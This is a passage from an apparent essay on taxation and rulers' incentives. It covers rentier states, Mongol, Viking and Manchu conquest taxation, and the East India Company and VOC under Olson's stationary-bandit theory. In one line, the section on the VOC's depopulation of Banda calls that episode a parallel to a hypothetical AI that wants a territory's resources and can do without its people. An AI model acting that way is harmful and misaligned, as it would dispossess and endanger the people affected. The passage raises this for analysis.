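These histories show governments changing policy, which Weigel's experiment could not do. But Prichard has to judge from the record whether a tax dispute caused a reform or merely came before it. Ghana was also returning to competitive elections in the 1990s, so its government risked losing votes as well as revenue.

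### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

If rulers accept limits because they need taxes, those with another source of income should accept fewer. Medieval kings behaved this way towards their lenders. John Veitch, cited by North and Weingast, found that kings mostly honoured their debts but turned on a lender when a bigger source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to lend on a larger scale.

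A rentier state funds itself with income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970 with Iran in mind. A government can pump oil with a few thousand workers and foreign equipment, and guard the wells with a small part of its army. If oil brings in 90 percent of a ruler's revenue, his taxpayers can withhold at most the other 10 percent, which leaves them about as weak as Parliament was under James II. Income from AI systems that needed few workers could have a similar effect.

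In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after accounting for income and other differences. Low taxes were only one of his explanations. Oil money also pays for soldiers and favours to supporters, so a link between oil and autocracy is not by itself evidence for fiscal bargaining.

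Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries may have been autocratic for reasons that predated oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general they did not, and some of the estimates linked higher resource income to more democracy.

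Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after that change, they found that from about 1980 oil made autocracies less likely to become democracies.

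Researchers can often find an effect by choosing the date at which they split their data, but here there was good reason to expect one, since oil cannot free a ruler from depending on taxpayers while a foreign company keeps the profits. The remaining weakness is that many autocracies without oil became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, while the autocracies of the Middle East did not. Oil may be the reason, but the region differs in other ways too. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil income helps existing autocrats stay unaccountable. The evidence that oil undermines established democracies is much weaker, and Norway, for example, has remained a democracy with large oil revenues.

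### What force cannot cheaply take

Taxpayers win limits on a ruler's power when the ruler needs something that is hard to take by force. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping, but soldiers could not make the merchants bring more. Fifty years later, William III needed many times that sum, year after year, and could get it only from people who expected him to repay.

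A ruler who lives off oil wells or coltan mines has little reason to accept limits, because he can hold them with few men and little cooperation. Foreign aid and loans can also make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers, which is one reason Somaliland, whose unrecognized government could not borrow abroad, had to bargain with local merchants. A ruler who lives off harvests has some reason for restraint. Olson's bandit takes a smaller share so that farmers will keep planting, but he has no reason to share power unless the farmers can withhold their taxes together or will plant more only if someone can hold him to his promises.

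Rulers accept limits from the people who have what the rulers need. In England these were mainly landowners, who controlled Parliament, and financiers, who lent the government money. Much of the revenue that repaid the lenders came from taxes on everyday goods such as beer, and most beer drinkers could not vote.

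## How Mongol, Viking and Manchu conquerors turned plunder into taxes

Conquerors who want to tax a country usually know very little about it. An army can find silver by searching houses, but a regular tax requires lists of households and fields, and clerks who can read them. The Mongols in north China and Iran, the Vikings in England and the Manchus in China all took over lists and clerks from the people they had defeated. Some Mongol and Manchu commanders opposed replacing plunder with taxes because they gained more from plunder than their rulers did.

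### The khan's empty treasury

The Mongols invaded north China, then under the Jin dynasty, in 1211. By 1229, when Genghis Khan's son Ögedei became Great Khan, Mongol commanders were living off the districts they had captured. They took goods and labour whenever they wanted, enslaved people, turned farmland into grazing and kept the proceeds. *Organization of the Mongol Taxation Policy in the Conquered Lands* (Gatin, Abzalov and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing reached the khan's treasury, which encouraged the Mongol elite to think that settled people were useless. A commander who might leave on campaign the next year had little reason to spare his district, but the khan claimed every district and so stood to gain from whatever they produced later.

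A faction at the Mongol court, led by a man called Begder, wanted to wipe out the Chinese population and turn the whole country into pasture, according to *Sino-Mongol culture contacts in the XIII century* (de Rachewiltz, 1960). Yelü Chucai, a former Jin official who had become the court's astrologer and secretary, argued that the khan should tax north China instead. *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (Sletneva, 2022) reports his estimate that taxes would bring in 500,000 *liang* of silver (about 19 tonnes), 80,000 pieces of silk and more than 400,000 *shi* of grain (about 29,000 tonnes) every year.

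Gatin and colleagues think the pasture plan is an exaggeration, and they are probably right. The main account of Yelü Chucai's life is a 1267 memorial inscription by Song Zizhen, an official who had known him. De Rachewiltz notes that neither the Persian historians nor the Mongols' own *Secret History* mentions him. But the Mongols did take large tracts for grazing, so someone may well have proposed taking more. The appeal to revenue also fits what Yelü Chucai did on other occasions. When Kaifeng fell in 1233, he reportedly prevented a massacre by pointing out that the Mongols would lose the city's skilled craftsmen. De Rachewiltz concludes that he could save people only by appealing to the Mongols' greed.

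### Ten tax offices

With Ögedei's permission, Yelü Chucai divided north China into ten districts in 1229 and 1230 and set up a tax office in each, run by two civil officials who had worked for the Jin. These officials answered to the court instead of the local general. They collected taxes on land, adults and trade, along with the traditional Chinese duties on salt, liquor and iron. In September 1231 they presented the silver, silk and grain accounts to Ögedei. The total matched what Yelü Chucai had promised, and the khan immediately made him head of the secretariat.

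The generals resisted because they had lost income. One of them, supported by the khan's uncle, accused Yelü Chucai of treachery for employing former enemies. The army also kept taking supplies from the population as long as the war with the Jin lasted, even from many people who paid the new taxes. By 1233 the government had doubled the land tax on Chinese farmers.

After the Jin fell in 1234, Yelü Chucai persuaded Ögedei to order a census. It recorded about 1.7 million households, according to the history podcast Kings and Generals (2020), compared with 8.4 million in the last Jin count, in 1207. Many of the missing people had fled or become slaves, so deaths account for only part of the drop. Song Zizhen claimed that the slaves of Mongol princes and officers made up half the population.

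Yelü Chucai wanted the census so he could replace arbitrary levies with fixed taxes. Mongol officials wanted to tax every adult man, as they did in Central Asia. He won that argument by predicting that people would pay for one year and then run away. But Ögedei used the census to divide much of north China among his relatives and generals. He agreed that government officials should collect the taxes there, though the court gained real control of these estates only under Kublai Khan, who came to power in 1260.

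### Selling the right to tax

In tax farming, a ruler sells the right to collect taxes to someone who promises a fixed sum and keeps anything he collects above it. Ögedei turned to it in 1239. The yearly silver quota had risen from 10,000 ingots in 1230 to 22,000 by 1238, partly because the Mongols had conquered more territory. 'Abd al-Rahman, a Central Asian merchant, took over tax collection in north China at a quota of 44,000 ingots. Yelü Chucai had warned that only harsh laws could raise so much, and that people would lose everything and turn to robbery.

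A tax farmer who does not expect to keep his contract has the same incentives as a roving bandit. In the earlier example of a village with 100 goats, a ruler who was likely to stay gained by taking 20 a year. A merchant with a one-year contract would do better to take all 100 and pay the ruler out of the proceeds. The ruler gets his money at once and may not notice the damage until the next time the village is taxed.

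The merchants also lent money at high interest to people who could not pay, often using silver that Mongol princes had invested with them. Ögedei eventually ordered the treasury to pay debts that Kings and Generals puts at 76,000 ingots. Over two years, the higher quota would have brought in only 44,000 ingots more than the old one, so the treasury may have lost money on the change, while the princes and merchants who had made the loans got their money back.

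Ögedei had largely withdrawn from government, which left decisions to courtiers who wanted silver immediately. This seems more important than the short time horizon that Olson might attribute to him. Ögedei was drinking heavily and died in 1241, but his family expected to keep the throne. Shortly before his death he removed 'Abd al-Rahman, whom his widow soon reappointed.

### From Möngke's census to Ghazan's reforms

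Möngke, who became Great Khan in 1251, tried to restore order. His officials counted households from north China to the Russian city of Novgorod, partly to find taxpayers and recruits and partly to limit what collectors could demand. In 1252 he set the yearly tax in north China and Central Asia at 11 dinars for a rich person and one for a poor person. According to LibreTexts' *Administrative Reform in the Mongol Empire*, he also punished princes and generals, including his own son, who plundered civilians without permission.

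Tax rates did not stay fixed in Iran. According to Gatin and colleagues, a governor there named Arghun set a tax of seven dinars per person in the early 1250s and soon raised it to pay for wars. He farmed out the collection to local officials, who tortured people who couldn't pay and forced them to sell their families into slavery. Officials issued several warrants for the same tax, often on the pretext of collecting it years in advance. Some victims complained to the central government and won, but local officials then declared that these victims owed large arrears.

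Ghazan, the Mongol ruler of Iran from 1295 to 1304, had tax rates recorded in registers. A governor who changed them faced death, and the scribe who wrote out his order could lose a hand. Ghazan also suspended taxes in ruined districts and sent inspectors to check on collectors. According to his minister Rashid al-Din, Ghazan told his commanders that he would gladly join them in robbing the peasants if it made sense, and asked what they would eat once they had taken the peasants' oxen and seed. This is almost exactly Olson's argument, but Ghazan made it more than seventy years after the first Mongol invasion.

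Rashid al-Din had designed the reforms, and Gatin and colleagues suspect that he made earlier conditions look worse than they were. Some separate evidence suggests that the reforms worked. Hamdallah Mustawfi, a revenue official of the next generation, put the state's yearly income at about 17 million dinars before Ghazan and 21 million under him. He thought it had fallen to less than half that by about 1340, when the Mongol state in Iran was breaking up.

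### Viking settlers and tribute-takers

The Vikings' shift from raiding to tribute to settlement was uneven. In the 870s, after a decade of war, members of a Danish army shared out land in northern and eastern England, in the region later called the Danelaw, and began to farm it. Around 911, the West Frankish king gave the Viking leader Rollo land near the mouth of the Seine in return for keeping other Vikings out, and Rollo's successors enlarged it into Normandy. The Norman dukes remained rulers, but English kings had taken over the Danelaw by 954, and the settlers' descendants became their subjects.

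New Viking fleets began to attack England in the 980s. After one of them won the Battle of Maldon in 991, the Archbishop of Canterbury advised King Æthelred to pay the fleet to leave. The Franks had tried this in the ninth century, and *The Frankish Tribute Payments to the Vikings and their Consequences* (Coupland 1999) quotes writers of the time who complained that the payments were ruining the kingdom.

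Cohen (2018), in *Danegeld*, collects the tributes recorded in the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, a set of yearly entries that survives in several manuscripts.

| Year | Tribute in pounds of silver | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| 991 | 10,000 | |
| 994 | 16,000 | 22,000 in the peace treaty |
| 1002 | 24,000 | |
| 1007 | 36,000 | 30,000 in another manuscript |
| 1009 | 3,000 (East Kent only) | |
| 1012 | 48,000 | 8,000 in another manuscript |
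| 1018 | 82,500 | |

The main figures add up to £219,500. A pound was 240 silver pennies, so the payment of 1018 alone would have taken nearly 20 million coins. The historian John Gillingham argued that England could not have afforded the larger sums, while M. K. Lawson and D. M. Metcalf defended those figures. Cohen agrees with Lawson and Metcalf, because English mints seem to have struck enough coins, and churches and nobles had stores of silver.

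That shows the payments were possible, but not that the Chronicle's figures are right. The annalist was probably writing between 1016 and 1023. His figures of 24,000, 36,000, 48,000 and 72,000 (the 1018 payment without London's share) are all multiples of 12,000, which looks too regular for real accounts. But the treaty's figure for 994 is higher than his, so he did not always exaggerate. The tributes were probably enormous, but the exact totals are unreliable.

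Paying tribute may have been less foolish than it looks. Cohen estimates, from later rates of soldiers' pay, that keeping half the army of Wessex and Mercia in the field for a year would have cost about £27,100. The tribute of 1007 was £36,000, but the English army was also robbing people, and it wasn't stopping the Danes. The greater problem was that a bargain with one leader did not bind the next. The Norwegian Olaf Tryggvason promised in 994 never to return as an enemy and seems to have kept his word, but other fleets came.

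The English had already been paying Scandinavians, but in 1012 they began paying some of them for protection against others. The crews of 45 Danish ships changed sides that year and promised to defend England in return for food and clothing. King Æthelred paid £21,000 to such a fleet in 1014, the first clear case of the *heregeld*, or army tax.

### Cnut's English tax system

The Danish prince Cnut won the war for England in 1016. In 1018, as king, he collected the largest tribute of all, then sent most of his fleet home and kept 40 ships. He taxed the country through its existing shires and hides. Since at least the late seventh century, English kings had used hides, which were units of land, to assess what people owed. By 1002, collecting tribute for the Vikings had probably turned this into a national system of land taxation, which Cnut took over. He also kept English churchmen as advisers,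 and Archbishop Wulfstan of York drafted his laws.

Cnut's subjects got nearly twenty years without a major invasion, and their tax, the heregeld, paid for the fleet that helped deter one. But a landholder who failed to pay could lose his land to someone else who paid the tax due, which probably allowed rich men to buy land cheaply. Cnut's son Harthacnut suddenly quadrupled the heregeld in 1041 and put down the revolt this caused in Worcester with great violence. Edward the Confessor, from the old English dynasty, abolished the heregeld in 1051, although other land taxes continued.

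### How well Olson's theory fits the Vikings

In *Rational Bandits*, Kurrild-Klitgaard and Svendsen (2003) apply Olson's model to the Vikings. They argue that competing raiders plundered the same victims until raiding was no longer profitable, as fishing boats empty a sea because any fish one crew leaves will go to the next. Settling then became more profitable than raiding, and the most efficient raiders became stationary bandits.

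This fits Normandy quite well, since Rollo had good reason to keep other raiders away from land he meant to live on. It fits Cnut less well, because each national tribute from 991 to 1012 was larger than the one before, if the Chronicle's main figures are even roughly right. Falling returns from plunder were therefore probably not why he turned to ruling. He may have expected yearly taxes on England to bring in more than even a very large tribute. That is still Olson's reasoning, but without the step about over-plundering.

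The Danelaw is hard to use as evidence for or against the stationary bandit theory, because farmers who live on their own harvests are not stationary bandits and little is known about what the leaders collected. Svendsen (2019), in *From Raider to Ruler in a Predatory State*, admits that there is very little written evidence about Viking plunder, taxes and motives. In *Two bandits or more?* (2020), he suggests that explaining what happened in England takes more than Olson's two types of bandit, roving and stationary. This seems right, because a fleet that takes tribute and comes back a few years later fits neither type.

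Kurrild-Klitgaard and Svendsen show only that Viking history is consistent with Olson's theory, and other theories may fit it too. In *Kings and Vikings*, Baker and Bulte (2010) argue that people banded together in larger groups because of how attackers and defenders fought. Their explanation doesn't assume that anyone provided public goods.

### The Manchus in Beijing

The Manchus gained experience ruling a smaller Chinese population before they took Beijing. Their leader Nurhaci conquered Liaodong, a mostly Chinese region in the north-east, in 1621. After its people revolted, he had many educated Chinese killed in 1625. His son Hong Taiji recruited educated Chinese as officials but continued to raid the Ming empire to the south. In a campaign in 1642–43, his armies carried off more than 300,000 captives by their own count.

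In 1644 Chinese rebels captured Beijing and ended Ming rule there, and the Manchu regent Dorgon then drove them out. A Korean record describes Dorgon's brother Ajige proposing a great slaughter, after which most of the army would withdraw towards Manchuria. Ajige argued that the Manchus had been too lenient in Liaodong and had been killed as a result. Dorgon replied that Hong Taiji had wanted to move the capital to Beijing as soon as they took it, and the new Qing dynasty stayed in the city.

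Dorgon kept Ming officials in their posts and announced the end of three surtaxes that the Ming had added to pay for fighting the Manchus and the rebels. His Chinese adviser Fan Wencheng had urged him to forbid looting. The rebels had destroyed the latest tax registers, and some officials wanted to collect new ones from the provinces, but Fan said even the surviving older quotas might be too heavy. Despite the announcement, the Qing went on collecting part of one of the surtaxes.

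While Dorgon was promising lower taxes, his soldiers were killing and robbing people elsewhere. In 1645 they massacred the inhabitants of Yangzhou over several days. A survivor's account gives 800,000 dead, which historians consider far too high. Around Beijing, the government seized farmland for its bannermen, the hereditary soldiers of the conquest, and many farmers lost their homes or became tenants. It announced an end to the seizures in 1647 but did not stop them for good until 1669. Dorgon could gain from moderate taxes in the long run, but he had to reward his army immediately.

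The Qing kept tax rates moderate for much longer than the Mongols did. In 1712, the Kangxi emperor froze the number of units that owed the head tax at the previous year's level, about 24.6 million, so that population growth would not raise the total owed. By then the units were closer to shares of a local quota than a count of men. In the 1720s, his son's government merged most of the head tax into the land tax. China's population more than doubled over the next century and a half, so the official burden per person fell substantially.

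### Low taxes and officials nobody could watch

*Rock, Scissors, Paper* (Ma 2011) argues that China's emperors had a long time horizon and no rivals within a very large empire, which could lead them to keep taxes low and their dynasties stable. On this view, the Qing expected to stay in power and so gave up taxes that a revenue-maximizing ruler would normally collect.

Sng (2014), in *Size and dynastic decline*, focuses more on the officials who collected the taxes. The emperor could not watch them closely across such a large country, so they extorted money for themselves. Suppose the farmers in a district will revolt if they have to pay more than 30 sacks of grain, and unwatched officials take 20. The emperor can safely ask for only 10. If he could hold the officials to 5, he could ask for 25. The farmers pay 30 in both cases, so the official tax is a poor measure of how much people actually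 pay. In the 2011 version of the paper, Sng describes this as low state revenue despite a heavy burden on the poor.

Sng finds that the Qing taxed and governed most lightly in regions far from Beijing. This supports his explanation over Ma's, because an emperor's patience should apply to every province, while his ability to watch officials weakens with distance. But distant provinces could also have been poorer or costlier to collect from. Sng and Moriguchi (2014) compare China with Japan, a much smaller country whose government collected more per person and provided more local public goods. Japan's revenue grew with its population, while China's revenue shrank after 1750.

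In *The paradox of power*, Ma and Rubin (2019) argue that an absolute ruler could not simply pay his officials well and demand more tax from them, because they could not trust him. A ruler above the law who can see how much an official has collected can also confiscate it. Chinese emperors therefore paid low wages, asked for low taxes and let officials keep whatever extra they could take from the peasants. The officials could count on keeping it because the court had no good way of knowing how much it was. In the 2017 version, Ma and Rubin argue that an absolute ruler may even do best not to invest in better administration, since officials can trust him not to confiscate what he doesn't know they have.

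The reforms of the 1720s are a partial exception. The Yongzheng emperor legalized some of the extra fees, brought them under provincial control and used them to pay officials much higher salaries. The historian Madeleine Zelin found in *The Magistrate's Tael* (1984) that the system worked for a time but broke down later in the century, as his successors struggled to maintain it.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The Qing had reason for restraint because they feared revolt and expected to stay, but they had weak control over their officials, so much of the benefit never reached the farmers.

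### What the conquerors had to pay for

Olson's bandit has no followers to reward, but each of these conquerors had them. Ögedei gave away large parts of north China, Cnut collected £82,500 after he had won, and Dorgon seized farms for his bannermen. Only the ruler had a stake in the whole country's later income, and he had to satisfy men who wanted their share immediately. This helps explain why plunder continued well after a ruler had good reason to stop it. It also means a strong ruler could protect his subjects better than a weak one, as Ögedei's decline showed.

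The Manchus may have switched from plunder to taxes more quickly than the Mongols because they had employed Chinese officials for years before 1644. The Mongols opened their first regular tax offices in north China almost two decades after their invasion began. All three cases are also famous successes, at least for a time. Conquerors who never found anyone to run a tax system would be less likely to leave a state for historians to study.

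Local administrators made taxation possible, but they had interests of their own. Some of the men whom Yelü Chucai appointed to replace the plundering generals were corrupt. When complaints reached Ögedei, Yelü Chucai asked him not to judge all Confucian officials by what a few had done.

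## How trading companies became territorial rulers

By the early nineteenth century, the English East India Company, a London trading company, ruled most of India. It had no natural lifespan, so Olson's theory suggests that it should have taken more care of its taxpayers than a king who might die next year. But its directors were about six months' sail from Bengal, and most of the employees who governed for them hoped to make a fortune quickly and go home. Mongol and Manchu rulers had to reward followers who wanted their share immediately, whereas the company let people with similar motives run the government.

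### What a charter gave a company

A charter was a document in which a monarch or legislature granted a company special rights. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600. The Dutch States General chartered the English company's rival, known by its Dutch initials, VOC, in 1602. Each company received a monopoly on its country's trade with Asia, as a reward for investors who risked their money on long and dangerous voyages.

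This trade required force, because pirates, local rulers and other Europeans attacked merchant ships. European governments could seldom afford to send fleets so far, so they let the companies do their own fighting. According to *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020), such companies could raise armies and navies, make war and peace with non-European rulers, found colonies, collect taxes, mint coins and hold courts. The English company acquired several of these powers only through later charters. Both companies also attacked competitors to enforce their monopolies, a practice Phillips and Sharman liken to a protection racket.

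Investors began to leave their money in a company from one voyage to the next, so it could survive losing a fleet. It therefore had a longer time horizon than merchants who pooled their money for a single trip.

Stern (2011), in *The Company-State*, argues that the English company was a political body from the start. Historians had previously described it as a trading firm that became a government only in the mid-eighteenth century, and almost by accident. As Peers (2012) recounts in a review of the book, by the late 1680s the company had put down a rebellion in Bombay, gone to war with both Siam and the Mughal governor of Bengal, and given Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen. In 1715, its envoys to Delhi considered flattering the Mughal emperor by renaming Calcutta after him. They dropped the idea when they realized he might use the name as grounds to station officials there or tax the town.

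Stern's evidence is convincing for the towns the company already held. But a company that governs a few ports and earns its income from trade has little stake in the harvests of the surrounding country. The company acquired that stake when it began to rely on land taxes, and Olson's theory would predict a change in its behavior at that point.

### From trading posts to Bengal's revenue

For most of its first 150 years, the company was too weak to conquer much of India. Its war with the Mughals in the 1680s ended with the company apologising and paying a fine. It gained more by petitioning them, and in 1717 its envoys in Delhi obtained a decree that exempted its goods from customs duties in Bengal. Its employees, who were allowed to trade on their own account, soon claimed the exemption for their own goods too.

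As the Mughal Empire broke up, provincial governors became independent rulers, and the English and French companies raised armies of Indian soldiers. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, seized Calcutta after a dispute over its fortifications and the abuse of trading privileges. Robert Clive retook the town for the English company. In June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 men. The nawab's army was many times larger, but one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne.

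The company needed a stable government in Bengal, but its employees could profit from overthrowing one. Mir Jafar paid both the company and its employees, and Clive alone received £234,000. The company's council in Calcutta replaced Mir Jafar in 1760, restored him in 1763 and chose his successor in 1765, and senior employees took presents from the new ruler each time. A House of Commons committee later put the presents at more than £2 million over eight years.

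They also provoked a war over their private trade. Mir Qasim, whom they had installed in 1760, complained that English traders paid no duties while Bengali merchants did. When he abolished the duties for everyone, the English lost their advantage and the council in Calcutta went to war with him. The company's army defeated him and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar in 1764.

In 1765 the emperor made the company *diwan*, or revenue collector, of Bengal and neighbouring Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. This gave the company the taxes of some 25 to 30 million people, while the nawab stayed formally responsible for police and criminal justice.

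### The revenue collected during the famine

The rains failed in parts of Bengal and Bihar in 1768 and 1769. In January 1770, John Cartier, who headed the council in Calcutta, proposed cutting the land tax by about 7 percent in the districts that were suffering most. Ten days later he changed his mind, because people were still paying. That spring the council raised the tax by 10 percent on the advice of its chief Bengali administrator.

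The company bought rice for its soldiers, and some of its employees and their Indian agents cornered local grain supplies. The company also helped pay for rice kitchens, but those in Calcutta and Burdwan fed only about 3,000 people a day. By the middle of 1770, people were starving across much of the province.

The traditional estimate is ten million deaths, or a third of the population, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives this as an upper figure. But nobody had counted the population, and many of the missing had moved away. The historian Rajat Datta puts the deaths at about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson also considers ten million very unlikely, but gives no estimate of his own.

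The tax figures are better documented. *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (Hunter, 1868) reprints an account of Bengal that its governor, Warren Hastings, sent to London in 1772. Land revenue had been 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69. It fell to 13.1 million in the year of the drought, then rose to 14.0 million in the year with the most deaths and 15.7 million in the year after. Hastings explained that collectors had kept revenue up by force, partly by making survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

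A stationary bandit planning for the long term would have eased the tax in a drought, for the reason Ghazan gave his commanders in Iran. The company didn't cause the drought, and it had too few trained officials to know which villages could pay. But ignorance doesn't easily explain Cartier's change of mind, since he knew people were suffering and took their payments as a reason not to help. Hastings then auctioned the right to collect taxes for five years at a time, and many bidders promised more than the land could yield. Large arrears followed, as they had under Ögedei.

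### Adam Smith on merchants as rulers

Adam Smith argued in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), more than two centuries before Olson, that a ruler gains when his people produce more. Smith thought this was especially true in Bengal, where most revenue came from land. As sovereign there, the East India Company should have wanted Indian goods to fetch high prices and as many merchants as possible to compete for them, but because it was also a merchant, it wanted to buy those goods cheaply and keep other buyers out.

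An example with invented numbers shows how these interests conflict. Suppose cloth is worth 10 rupees a bolt at the port, and the company takes half of what a district's weavers earn as tax. The weavers make 20 bolts for every rupee per bolt they keep after tax. If many merchants compete to buy the cloth, its price rises to 10 rupees. The weavers then keep 5 rupees a bolt and make 100 bolts, and the company collects 500 rupees in tax.

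Now suppose the company forbids anyone else to buy and pays only 6 rupees a bolt. The weavers keep 3 rupees a bolt and make 60 bolts. The company makes a trading profit of 240 rupees, but its tax revenue falls to 180, so its total is 420 instead of 500. The weavers' income falls from 500 to 180.

The company could also have made 500 rupees by abolishing the tax and paying 5 rupees a bolt. Its monopoly does extra damage here because it adds to a tax that the company has already set as high as it profitably can. This fits the argument in *Adam Smith on the Wretched Spirit of Monopoly in the East Indies* that Smith objected to combining economic and political power as well as to monopoly itself.

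Smith blamed the directors' mistake on ignorance and the habits of merchants. He thought their employees' interests were a deeper problem, because even perfect information would not have made the employees govern well. In the example, an employee who ran the monopoly for himself would keep the 240 rupees, while the company lost 320 in tax. Employees also traded in many more goods than the company did, including food. Smith had heard at second hand that some chief clerks made peasants plough up poppies and sow grain to raise the price of opium the clerks already held, or plough up grain and sow poppies when they wanted more opium. In the quarrel with Mir Qasim, employees did use the company's army for their private trade.

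Smith called the company's rule a very singular government in which every official wanted to leave the country as soon as he could. Once an official had gone home with his fortune, Smith wrote, he was "perfectly indifferent though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake". More than half of the civil servants the company sent to Bengal between 1707 and 1775 died in India, which gave the others another reason to hurry. Officials who hoped to leave soon were in much the same position as an armed group that expects to lose its village next year.

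Phillips and Sharman take a more positive view of private trade. They think the English company managed distant employees well partly because it let them trade for themselves, which gave them a reason to stay and help the business grow. By contrast, Portuguese officials in Asia served three-year terms and used them to divert the king's revenue to themselves. Both accounts can be right about different periods. Before Plassey, an English trader who cheated a weaver might lose his supplier to a competitor, and the nawab could punish him, but after Plassey the trader could send soldiers to coerce the weaver.

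Shareholders had employees and relatives to look after, which gave them less reason to protect the company's long-term income. In passages he added in 1784, Smith wrote that many people bought shares mainly for the votes, which gave them influence over appointments in India. A shareholder who could send a nephew to Bengal for a few years might gain more from the nephew's fortune than he lost in dividends.

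In Bengal, the company's directors had a lasting claim to the revenue, but men who planned to leave decided how to collect it. The company's record therefore does not refute Olson's claim about incentives. It shows that a permanent organization can still be run for short-term gain, because the time horizon that matters is that of the people who make the decisions.

### Why the VOC replaced the people of Banda

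Disobedient employees cannot be blamed in the same way for the VOC's conquest of the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. In the early seventeenth century, the tiny islands produced nearly all the world's nutmeg and mace. The VOC had pressed Bandanese leaders into treaties that promised it the whole crop at low prices, but they and other islanders kept selling to English, Javanese and Malay traders, some of whom brought food the islanders needed.

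In 1621 the VOC's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded the Banda Islands with a large fleet. He had already told the company's directors that they could not carry on trade without war, or war without trade. His men burned villages, Japanese mercenaries executed more than forty Bandanese leaders, and the company shipped hundreds of captives to its headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Others starved in the hills or escaped by boat. Perhaps 1,000 people remained on the islands, out of a population often estimated at 15,000. These estimates are rough, and an unknown number of the missing survived elsewhere.

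Coen divided the nutmeg groves into plots and granted them to Dutch settlers, who had to sell their crop to the VOC at fixed prices. Enslaved people from other parts of Asia did the work. The VOC also brought some enslaved Bandanese back to teach the newcomers how to tend the trees.

An encompassing interest did not protect the Bandanese, because the VOC had a stake in their nutmeg but not in them. It could replace their labour, and as independent sellers they threatened its monopoly. The VOC also did not want the islands to produce as much as possible, since a monopoly seller, unlike a ruler who taxes a share of income, may gain from a smaller harvest. Smith reported that the Dutch burned spices in good years, paid people to strip wild trees on other islands, and had reduced the population of several of the Moluccas to little more than their garrisons needed. Banda is therefore a closer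 parallel than Bengal to an AI that wants a territory's resources and can do without its people.

In western Java, the VOC needed far more workers than it could easily import, so it left the farmers in place. It relied on compulsion as much as on reward to get their work. From the early eighteenth century, it made local lords deliver coffee at prices it set, and the lords ordered their peasants to grow the crop. When the company cut the price in the 1720s, some growers destroyed their trees.

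The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670 to trade furs in what is now Canada, had similar legal powers but used them very differently. Phillips and Sharman note that it depended almost completely on indigenous people for its pelts. Hunters knew the country and could take their furs elsewhere, so driving them out would have ruined the business. The company was also too weak to conquer them, which makes it hard to tell how much of its restraint came from needing their skills. Still, the contrast with Banda suggests that how a company treats people depends less on its charter than on whether it needs them in particular and whether they can refuse.

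### How Parliament gained control of the English company

At first, Parliament's interest in Bengal probably made things worse for Bengal's taxpayers. The company and the government disagreed about who owned the new revenue. Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part I*, drawing on research by the political scientist Swati Srivastava, describes a series of fights over whether the company had its own claim to sovereignty. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, which gave the company another reason to keep tax collections high.

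The East India Company ran out of money after a banking crisis in 1772 left it unable to borrow enough. It had raised its dividend while its military costs grew and unsold tea piled up in London. The British government lent it £1.4 million and imposed conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal, created a Supreme Court in Calcutta and barred senior officials from private trade and from taking presents. Ministers also gained the right to see the company's letters about revenue and government.

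This resembles the fiscal bargaining through which Parliament had gained power over English kings. The company accepted limits because it needed a lender and had to renew its charter periodically. Bengal's taxpayers had no part in the bargain. They could not vote in London or collectively refuse to pay their taxes, so they benefited only to the extent that members of Parliament cared about them or feared that the company's next crisis would cost Britain money.

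The Act was not enough. The company's shares, which had traded at £284 in 1769, fell to £122 by 1784, when Smith judged that it was again close to bankruptcy. That year Parliament set up a Board of Control to supervise the company's government of India. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, gave revenue officials much higher salaries and stopped them trading. This was a more direct remedy than orders from London for the problem Smith had described, because an official could now make a good living without robbing anyone and could lose it if he did. But Cornwallis also excluded Indians from nearly all senior posts, so the men in charge still expected to leave India.

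### A land tax fixed for ever

With the Permanent Settlement of 1793, Cornwallis tried to make the company's promises believable. The company recognized Bengal's *zamindars*, who had collected land tax for the Mughals, as owners of the land. It permanently fixed the tax they owed, so that they could improve their estates without fear of an increase.

The company's promise never to raise the land tax protected landlords but did little to protect their tenants from rent increases. The tax was also so high at first that many landlords fell behind, and the company auctioned their estates. As farming expanded, the surviving landlords kept the gains, which weakened the company's reason to invest. Under Olson's reciprocal rule, a ruler's spending depends on his share of any extra income, and the company could gain from a bigger harvest only through other taxes.

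In much of southern and western India, the company later taxed cultivators directly instead of through landlords. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) compared districts that had been under the two systems, long after independence. Farm yields were about 16 percent higher where cultivators had held the land rights, and wheat yields were 23 percent higher. These districts also had more irrigation and better health and schooling. Officials might have chosen landlords for poorer places, but the advantage remained when Banerjee and Iyer used the date of conquest to account for this. Areas that the British annexed between 1820 and 1856 mostly got cultivator systems because official opinion had turned against landlords by then.

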